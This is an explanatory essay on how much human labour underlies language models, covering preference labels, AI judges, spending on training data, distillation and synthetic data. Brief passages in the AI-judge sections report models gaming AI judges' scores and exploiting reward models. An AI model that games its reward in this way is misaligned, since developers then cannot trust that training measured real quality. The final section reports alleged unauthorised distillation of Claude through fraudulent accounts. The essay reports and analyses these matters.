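Prompting also produced some of the gain without any training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They still preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the prompted GPT-3, so training on the labels improved the output more than prompting did.

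A rough calculation shows how little information the rankings could have contained. The order of nine answers holds at most $\log_2(9!)$, or about 18.5 bits, so 33,000 rankings hold at most 76 kilobytes, while GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text come to more than a terabyte. The 13,000 demonstrations contained more information than the rankings, but still far less than the training text. This much data is enough to steer a model towards one of the ways it can already respond, but far too little to supply the knowledge that separates a large model from a small one.

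The labels were valuable largely because they matched what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both versions did slightly worse than the model trained only on the 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections were mostly tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification, and contained little of the open-ended work that customers asked for.

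### AI judges in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, uses preference labels supplied by another model. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they use it.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared human and AI labelling at the company Skywork AI. They had either people or AI judges check public preference pairs of uneven quality, then trained reward models on the results. Checking by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Checking by people gave a score 2.3 points above the starting model's. Showing the AI judges similar examples labelled by people raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI judges without those examples.

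A second experiment varied the help that the human labellers received:

| What the labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and the choice of subset alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided people is therefore no more convincing than the gain from unaided AI. The large improvement, 3.2 points, came from people who looked up facts, had an AI assistant run the code, and then made the final decision. Human and AI labour complemented each other, so the improvement should not be credited to people alone.

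The test covered only the first of eight rounds of labelling, and Liu and colleagues suggest that weak AI judges may explain the poor result for AI alone. Judges have since improved. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured how closely AI judges agree with people who assess user interface designs. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5.4 reached 0.48 against the majority of human votes, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. Pairs of human experts averaged 0.724. These figures come from one narrow field, but the gap between AI judges and human experts is closing there without more labels from the people in the study.

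Agreement is also higher on easy cases. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people checked 100 pairs that three AI votes had already labelled. The label matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when the AI votes were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. The samples are small, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

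The remaining disagreements matter more when they follow a pattern. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as having high noise and low bias, and AI feedback as having low noise and high bias. If five people each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But if an AI judge favours long answers, asking it five times mostly repeats the same mistake, and the model being trained learns to write long answers.

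Such biases occur in practice. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges sometimes respond to superficial features, such as the year of a cited work or the length of an answer. In preliminary experiments for *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against AI judges tended to game the score, and the researchers had to add safeguards.

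Reward models trained on human labels have the same weakness, though. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) notes that models can exploit these reward models, which also generalise poorly to unfamiliar inputs. Strong AI judges that reason before deciding generalise better but cost more to run. So even where people give better judgements than an AI judge, a small reward model trained on those judgements may be worse than the AI judge.

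### Whole training runs with AI labels

Agreement with people is only an indirect measure of a label's worth. A better test is to train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then compare the results. The best-known tests of this kind are older, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) both still cite work by Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback.

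Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on both kinds of labels. The AI labels came from a larger PaLM 2, which judged each pair twice with the answers in opposite orders, because the order affected its choice. People then judged the trained models' answers:

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to fine-tuning alone | 73% | 71% |
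| Helpful dialogue: preferred to fine-tuning alone | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, people had no significant preference between the two kinds of model. Training on both kinds of labels was no better than training on human labels alone. These tasks are much easier to judge than, say, a legal contract. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* also describes some later research in which AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct.

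*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human labels for harmful content with 16 short written principles. A model trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies and had another model use the principles to compare pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and continued as in RLHF.

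The resulting model was less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. But the comparison was not entirely fair to the human labels, because they dated from when the instructions favoured evasive answers. The crowdworkers who evaluated the models were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better description of what the researchers wanted. With principles, they could change that description without paying for new labels.

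### Asking people about the hard cases

If AI judges are reliable on easy pairs, people's time is best spent on the hard ones. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a study done mainly at Microsoft, tried to find the hard pairs automatically. The researchers had an AI judge label every pair, trained a reward model on the labels, and then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with each label. If the reward model disagrees with a label even after training on it, the pair is probably either mislabelled or hard.

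The method reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends those with the next strongest to people. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels, together with AI labels that look reliable, and repeats the process. Xu and colleagues report that on two datasets this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

Human labels make up 7% of the labels in such a system, but their share of its performance could still be large if measured by the effect of removing them, because people label the few pairs that the AI judge gets wrong. The method also needs an AI judge that is already roughly right, because a bias shared by nearly all its labels would look like agreement.

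Another approach is to use a small set of human labels to predict labels for more data. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) predicted labels from a language model's internal activity and compared training on them with training on 50,000 original labels. In a small human evaluation, the predicted labels did better than the original ones with one training method and worse with another. The value of a label, like that of web text, evidently depends on the algorithm that uses it.

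### New abilities or old ones?

All these methods use surprisingly little data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. This idea is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

The hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference labels. Evaluators tended to prefer the model's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much fine-tuning data. LIMA also did better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, although the two had different pretraining. Claude and GPT-4 generally beat LIMA. LIMA was less reliable when a request was meant to cause harm, responding safely to 6 of 10 such prompts.

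An experiment by Lee and colleagues on helpful dialogue further supports the hypothesis. The judge was an exact copy of the model they were about to train. People preferred the trained model 66% of the time. The feedback couldn't have added knowledge from another model, so the training must have made better use of knowledge already in the model.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea measurable by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. The program may use a pretrained model. If the model can already do the task, a short instruction or a small adjustment to its parameters is enough. If not, the program has to contain the missing knowledge, which makes it long.

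The researchers estimated this program length for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. A few kilobytes could be enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. In other cases the program needed megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training reduced it to less than a kilobyte. Post-training made it easy to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible. For a user who can't write a gigabyte-long program, an ability that requires one might as well be absent.

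Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. If post-training only revealed a fixed set of abilities, its benefits should level off after a modest number of examples. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites work by Raghavendra and colleagues in which the gains kept growing with the amount of fine-tuning data. It also cites a study by Ackerman and Panickssery in which post-training gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing. In the paper's own experiments, post-training weakened that ability in some models. Changes in both directions are hard to explain if post-training affects only style.

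The hypothesis seems about right for the tone and format of a general assistant, where a thousand good examples have a large effect. It is weaker for skills that pretraining text barely covers, and it has little bearing on long reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, which uses far more compute than InstructGPT did. Even where the hypothesis holds, the human contribution only moves to an earlier stage, because people wrote most of the pretraining text.

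### What people supply when an AI does the labelling

In Constitutional AI, people supplied much more than the 16 written principles, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a model generated another 140,335 from examples. The final reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people made over 40% of its labels. The model that wrote the criticisms of replies had already been trained on human feedback through RLHF.

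People also contribute less visibly, through the judge's own training. Many developers train their judges on the outputs of closed models such as GPT and Claude, which themselves rely heavily on human annotation (*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, 2025). In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, even the "gold-standard" judge that the other judges learn to match is a model, gpt-oss-120b. Such a project can accurately report that it bought no preference labels and still depend on judgements that another company paid for years earlier. Developers can reuse these older judgements, although they may not cover new kinds of work.

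People also check the quality of the AI labels. Lee and colleagues chose the prompt for their AI judge by measuring its agreement with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task, and then had people judge the trained models. These checks take far fewer human judgements than labelling a whole training set, but developers need new judgements whenever the AI judge or the task changes. In the study of user interfaces, comparison with human votes showed that GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence to its instructions that asked it to be more conservative raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48.

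## What does spending on human data show?

Few developers publish experiments on the labels and tasks they buy, but some of their spending is public. A company that pays an expert $100 to write a task could have rented $100 of computing time instead, so it presumably expects the task to be at least as useful as the computing time. Spending is therefore evidence of the value of buying a little more human data, but not of the total value of human data.

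The price developers pay for data doesn't show how much they would lose if they had none of it. They copied most web text without paying, yet language models would not exist without that text.

Prices also depend on the seller. A lawyer won't write training tasks for much less than she could earn from clients, so her rate mostly reflects the market for legal work. People who wrote web pages were paid nothing because they had already written them for other reasons, and crawlers could copy the pages without permission. Some publishers and platforms, including The Atlantic and Reddit, have since sold licences to AI companies, though the contracts did not make their text any more useful to a model.

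### The cost of writing it all again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated the replacement cost of the free text, meaning what a developer would have to pay people to write the same amount from scratch. They did this for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared each estimate with the cost of training the model.

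They deliberately chose low numbers. Their imaginary writers produce 30 words a minute, which leaves no time for thinking, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, this gives:

$$\frac{40{,}000{,}000}{30 \times 60} \approx 22{,}222 \text{ hours}, \qquad 22{,}222 \times 3.85 \approx 85{,}555 \text{ dollars}$$

The publisher actually spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, over 370 times as much. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. By the same method, those words would cost about $24 billion.

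According to the paper's abstract, the datasets would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. GPT-4's ratio is 300, but DeepSeek-V3's is 6,000, well above that range. The ratio is a poor measure of how much a model depends on human text, because a developer that halves its training costs doubles the ratio without using any more of that text.

Many developers also train on copies of the same pages, so charging each of them the full replacement cost counts the same writing many times. The method treats all words as equally valuable, whereas a developer paying by the word would buy far fewer and choose them carefully. However, the Britannica example suggests that good text would cost much more per word. Because the first two errors raise the estimate and the third lowers it, the $24 billion is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what the text is worth to a developer.

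Kandpal and Raffel want to show that developers owe writers compensation, and the cost of the labour is a reasonable place to start. It establishes that the unpaid effort was very large compared with training budgets. But it doesn't measure how much that effort improved the models, since a page can take a long time to write and not improve a model at all.

They also found that for 3 of 10 companies, the dataset would have cost more than a year's revenue. Revenues have grown a lot since then. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

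### Labels against compute

New labels and tasks have a market price. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the total estimated 2024 revenue of companies that sell human-made training data, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, with the compute cost of leading models released that year. By this estimate, labelling cost about 3.1 times as much. The paper names six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

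The revenue and compute figures don't cover the same things. Vendor revenue includes a year's sales to all customers, whether the data was for released models, abandoned models or tests. The compute figure covers only the final training runs of particular models, and none of the models named is from Google. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it leaves out the experiments developers run beforehand.

Those experiments cost more than the final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. If those shares held across the market, the ratio of 3.1 would fall to 0.30, 0.38 or 0.70 when labelling is compared with all research compute. OpenAI's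 share is probably the best guide to the large American developers, and it would mean that labelling cost around a third as much as research compute.

Even that figure may be too high. Scale AI's revenue from all its customers in 2024 was about $870 million, or 17% of what OpenAI alone spent on research compute.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They say that Mercor largely drove the increase and don't expect it to continue. But Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024. A company so much smaller than Scale AI can't have driven the growth of the whole market, so the 88-fold figure is probably closer to an average of the vendors' separate growth rates.

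The ratio of data cost to compute cost is higher in their case studies. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 annotations. They price the annotations at $60,000, which is 167 times the cost of the compute. For MiniMax-M1, they assume that each of 140,000 training examples would cost $100 if a person labelled it. That makes $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 cost of compute, but nobody knows how many of the examples people labelled. Both ratios omit the cost of pretraining the underlying models.

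SkyRL-SQL used about 60 cents of compute per annotation. The company Mechanize estimates that frontier developers spend around $2,400 of compute on each reinforcement learning task. Barber and Denain compare this with the usual task price of $200 to $2,000. At those prices, the human work costs between 8% and 83% as much as the compute. Larger models and more attempts per task can therefore make compute the larger expense, reversing the ratio found in a small project.

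Company accounts allow a further check. Epoch AI divided the expenses of three developers into compute, staff and other costs. Whatever remains after compute and, where possible, staff is the most that a developer can have spent on outside data:

| Developer and period | Research compute | Ceiling on data purchases | Ceiling relative to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including all staff | 71% |
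| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $86 million | 61% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $48 million | 26% |

The true amounts must be well below these ceilings, because the remainder also pays for other expenses, such as marketing and, in Anthropic's case, all salaries. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI assumes that all the money reported for training went to compute. Even so, unless their accounting is quite unusual, none of these companies spent more on outside data than on research compute.

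PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a direct but second-hand figure for OpenAI, a forecast of $500 million for a year's training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts the company's expected training costs at over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026. On these figures, data would cost about 3% to 6% as much as training. However, the $500 million forecast may be out of date or cover only licences for existing text.

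### Revenue and pay

Vendors of human data have grown very quickly since 2024. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment business and now hires professionals to write tasks and judge models' answers. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of this, or $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

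Sacra gives a much larger figure for Mercor, estimating that its annualised gross revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualised revenue extends the current pace to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has sold. At the end of 2025, Mercor's annualised revenue was $760 million, about twice its sales that year.

Gross revenue also overstates what people earn. Mercor pays about two thirds of it to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. For the first half of 2026, that would be roughly $410 million. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so revenue grew somewhat faster than the direct costs of the work.

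An earlier figure is roughly consistent with this. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that Mercor was paying over 30,000 contractors more than $1.5 million a day in February. That is about $550 million a year, a little over two thirds of the $760 million pace, and only about $50 per contractor per day. Pay went up to $100 an hour, so most contractors must have been working a few hours a week or earning far less than the top rate.

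Part of what vendors sell comes from software rather than human work. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Salaries don't include contractors' pay, but the comparison suggests that a good deal of software goes into the product.

### From crowd work to expert tasks

In 2023, data annotation of all kinds paid around $1 to $50 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. Most contractors earn far less. The work has also changed. Early labellers mostly compared short answers, which many people can do. Doctors, lawyers and engineers now write problems from their own fields and decide what counts as a correct solution.

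Vendors that once sold mainly labels, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now also sell RL environments. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs them. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one person told Barber and Denain in an interview that a faithful copy of a product like Slack could cost $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

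Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment or task as for non-exclusive use. The task is just as useful for training either way, so most of the exclusive price is for keeping it from competitors. A developer that buys exclusively might spend $5 million where a rival spends $1 million on material of the same quality.

Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year starting September 2025. Whether it did is not public. That sum would be about a quarter of its spending on research compute in 2025, but only 8% of its annualized spending on research compute in the first half of 2026. Adding it to vendors' label sales could count some spending twice, because the same vendors sell both labels and environments.

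Some of the spending never reaches a vendor. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were bringing substantially more of the work in-house. Developers would then record this spending as salaries, and vendor revenue could fall even if people supplied as much data as before. Vendors also want customers outside AI development. Mercor expects model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so we may learn little from its future growth about how frontier developers train their models.

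### Why spending is rising

Much of the increase in spending on human data comes from larger budgets. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. If the company had spent a constant fraction of that amount on human data, its data spending would also have grown about fivefold.

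Mercor's sales in the first half of 2026 were 3.4 times its average half-year sales in 2025. The increase over the first half of 2025 was larger, because the company grew throughout that year. But Mercor is one vendor, and it may have taken business from others. Without totals for the whole market, it isn't possible to tell whether spending on human data has grown faster or slower than spending on compute.

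Harder tasks also raise spending. As models learn to do what an ordinary worker can judge, developers have to hire people with scarcer skills, whose time costs more. If the average rate goes from $20 to $100 an hour, a developer spends five times as much for the same number of hours. Larger training runs give developers another reason to pay more for careful work, even if the model needs no more tasks than before, because a flawed $200 task can waste $2,400 of compute.

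Greater dependence on people is much harder to infer from spending. Suppose a training run needs one hour of expert work for every $2,400 of compute. At $50 an hour, the experts receive about 2% of the combined cost. If their rate doubles, they receive 4%, although the run needs the same number of hours as before and would stop without them in either case.

Suppose instead that developers can trade human work against compute, and that performance depends on compute $C$ and human work $H$ as

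$$Q = C^{a}H^{b}$$

A developer that spends its money well will then divide it between compute and human work in the ratio $a$ to $b$. If it spends 90% on compute and 10% on human work, doubling the human work improves the model as much as increasing compute by about 8% (a factor of $2^{1/9}$). The same spending is therefore consistent with total dependence on human work or with only a modest benefit from more of it, depending on how easily one input can replace the other.

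Larger budgets and harder tasks can explain most of the rise in spending, and the case that developers have become more dependent on paid human work is weak. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable, but his company sells that knowledge. OpenAI forecast that its spending on training data would fall over time while its training costs rose.

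## How much human data is hidden in distilled models and synthetic data?

A developer that trains a model on the output of another company's model can benefit from the human data that company collected or bought. The developer's own records will show little human data and little compute, even if the other model needed a lot of both.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In the original method, the student imitates the teacher's probabilities. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that ends "the beginning of a beautiful", with the last word missing. Google's model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and low ones to words such as "future" and "story". The student can learn from the probabilities of all the possible endings, whereas a page written by a person would show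 it only one ending.

If $p_T(a)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $p_S(a)$ is the student's, the student learns to minimise

$$-\sum_a p_T(a)\,\ln p_S(a)$$

In ordinary training, $p_T$ would be 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all the others. This treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so an image classifier gets the same penalty for mistaking a dog for a fox as for a pizza, as Quanta Magazine explains. A developer that uses a competitor's model usually can't see all of the model's probabilities, but it can still train on the model's text.

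DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and keeps 97% of its average score on GLUE, a set of language tests (77.0 against 79.5). It was trained on the same human text as BERT, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so distillation did not reduce the amount of human text used. DistilBERT also started with parameters copied from every second layer of BERT. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points lost when it was no longer trained to match BERT's output probabilities.

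Epoch AI puts DistilBERT's training compute at 3% of BERT's, but that figure probably comes from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained model. Sanh and colleagues give no compute figure for BERT. They trained DistilBERT for about 720 chip-hours and compare this with RoBERTa's 24,576, a ratio of 2.9%.

### Counting the teacher

Whichever model is the right comparison, the 3% leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher. If training a teacher takes 100 units of compute and distilling a student takes 3, the first student takes 103 in total. If a hundred students share the same teacher, the average falls to 4 units per student.

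*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured when distillation is more efficient than ordinary training, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is more efficient. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient, but only up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size. With enough text or compute, ordinary training does at least as well. Improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, beyond which it made the student worse.

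The saving is therefore real for a developer that already has a teacher, but misleading as a measure of the whole field's progress. Anson Ho explains in his review for Epoch AI that studies usually count only the smaller model's compute, so work inherited from the larger one looks like an efficiency gain. The compute used to generate the training text can also go uncounted. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that data generation takes about 20% of AI companies' compute.

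Counting only the student's data leads to the same mistake. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft. Its training data consisted of 6 billion tokens selected from the web and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. A table in *Dr. Boot* (2025) gives a score of 29.3% for CodeGen-Mono, which had 12 times as many parameters as phi-1 and 82 times as much training data.

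phi-1 took four days on eight A100 chips, which can perform at most about $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in that time. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$. If GPT-3.5 needed at least as much, phi-1's teacher used over 300 times as much compute as phi-1 did. GPT-4 also contributed, because the team used it to train the classifier that selected educational code. Both OpenAI models had learned from far more human text than phi-1's 7 billion tokens.

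Only part of the human data behind GPT-3.5 should be counted toward phi-1, since GPT-3.5 also served millions of other users. phi-1 scored slightly higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5, which got 47%, probably partly because phi-1 focused narrowly on programming and trained on exercises similar to the test. But its score doesn't show that a model can learn to program from 7 billion tokens without help from a model trained on far more.

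### Where people come in

Synthetic data takes several forms, and human work enters each of them differently.

- **Answers from a stronger model.** The developer sends questions to a teacher and records its answers, often with the reasoning. People wrote many of the questions, and human text and judgements shaped the teacher.
- **Rephrased web pages.** A model rewrites an existing page, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The facts mostly come from whoever wrote the page.
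- **Generated textbooks.** A model writes new text about a given topic. There is no single source page, so the content comes from whatever the model learned in its own training.
- **Filtered solutions.** A model attempts many problems, and a program or another model discards the wrong answers. People supply the problems, or the program that generates them, and they design the check.

Someone has to decide what generated textbooks should cover, even though they seem the least dependent on people. For phi-1.5, the successor to phi-1, researchers chose 20,000 topics, and a model used them to generate about 20 billion tokens. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the only non-synthetic training data was 6 billion tokens of code. The team concluded that building a good dataset took compute, careful choice of topics, and an understanding of the gaps in the model's knowledge.

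Filtering model-generated solutions works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics. Developers can also use the check as a reward in reinforcement learning, which may reduce the need for human examples much further.

### Synthetic text against human text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these kinds of text with ordinary web pages. Mistral 7B, a small open model, generated the synthetic text by rephrasing pages from Common Crawl or writing textbook chapters on topics drawn from them. The researchers trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens and measured their prediction error on a varied collection of human text.

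| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No significant improvement |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same error 5 to 10 times sooner, with large amounts of text |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5% for small training runs and rose with scale. Most of the text in a good mixture was therefore still written by people, although the team could have generated more synthetic text.

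A frontier developer would probably see a smaller gain than 5- to 10-fold. The comparison used unfiltered web pages, and Kang and colleagues liken rephrasing in an encyclopedic style to aggressive filtering, so a good filter might have achieved some of the same gain. Synthetic text also looked less attractive when they extrapolated to larger models.

When Llama 3 models did the rephrasing, the 8-billion-parameter version produced better text than the 3-billion-parameter version, but the 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain and was worse for encyclopedic rewriting. If the method worked mainly by passing on a strong model's knowledge, the largest model should have helped most. The benefit seems to come from cleaner and more varied wording, in which case most of the human contribution is in the original pages rather than in the rephrasing model.

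Tests on Olmo 3 gave similarly mixed results. Ettinger and colleagues trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score by 3 points, and reading-comprehension questions made from Wikipedia raised another group of scores by nearly 2. But four of the five synthetic parts of Nemotron-CC, a public dataset, did worse than natural text.

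The organisation of generated text may matter too. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that, in two model settings, synthetic textbooks were more useful for midtraining when organised as whole books. However, each version was trained only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. The generated books also still depend on existing documents, because the method needs a searchable index of them.

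### The human inputs to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a good model for tracing human contributions because its makers documented each stage. The midtraining token counts below are for the final mixture of 100 billion tokens.

| Stage | Inputs from people | Inputs from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic PDFs, code from GitHub, Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Page selection by classifiers, whose examples of good text included Reddit explanations and chatbot conversations |
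| Midtraining: unsynthesised text, 42 billion | Web pages, academic PDFs and code | Page selection by classifiers |
| Midtraining: mathematics, 19 billion | 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, mathematical web pages | Rewriting by Qwen3, new problems and solutions |
| Midtraining: Python, 10 billion | Code from GitHub | Rewriting for style and correctness |
| Midtraining: questions and answers, 14 billion | Reddit posts and comments, Wikipedia, other web pages | Questions by GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and others |
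| Midtraining: reasoning, 8 billion | Existing mathematics and programming problems | Reasoning by GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini and others |
| Midtraining: instructions, 6 billion | Older collections of tasks and demonstrations | Model-written answers |
| Extension to long documents, 50 to 100 billion | Long academic PDFs | Text extraction |
| Post-training | Questions from chatbot users, conversations by volunteers | Answers and reasoning |
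| Evaluation throughout | Test questions, annotators' decisions about private information | Some filtering |

The 57 billion synthetic tokens in midtraining are about 1% of the text in the first two stages. About 31 billion of them come from rewriting particular web pages, posts or programs, or from writing questions about them. The "synthetic" label is accurate, but it mostly describes who wrote the final wording, not where the material came from.

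That 1% can matter a great deal. In one test, midtraining on a mixture weighted towards general questions and answers gave a mathematics score of 27.5. A mixture weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning gave 60.8, but worse results on general knowledge. Assigning credit in proportion to the number of tokens would miss most of this effect.

In the dataset with the least direct human input, a program generated the problems, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote the reasoning, and another program discarded wrong answers. No person labelled or answered any of the examples. But the dataset provides only 0.16% of the midtraining text, and the model that learned from it had already been trained on trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. People also wrote the programs, trained GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and set the test questions that the team used to judge whether the data helped. A claim that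 one stage used no human labels can therefore be true and still badly mislead readers about how much the whole model depended on people.

Olmo 3's published efficiency figures have the same problem. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model comes close to Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But Qwen3 wrote part of Olmo 3's mathematical text, so Olmo 3 benefited indirectly from the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train it. Similarly, the estimated training cost of $2.75 million excludes the cost of building Qwen3 or GPT-4.1. Nobody has measured how much worse Olmo 3 would be without the text that these teacher models wrote.

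### The allegations against three Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
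|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

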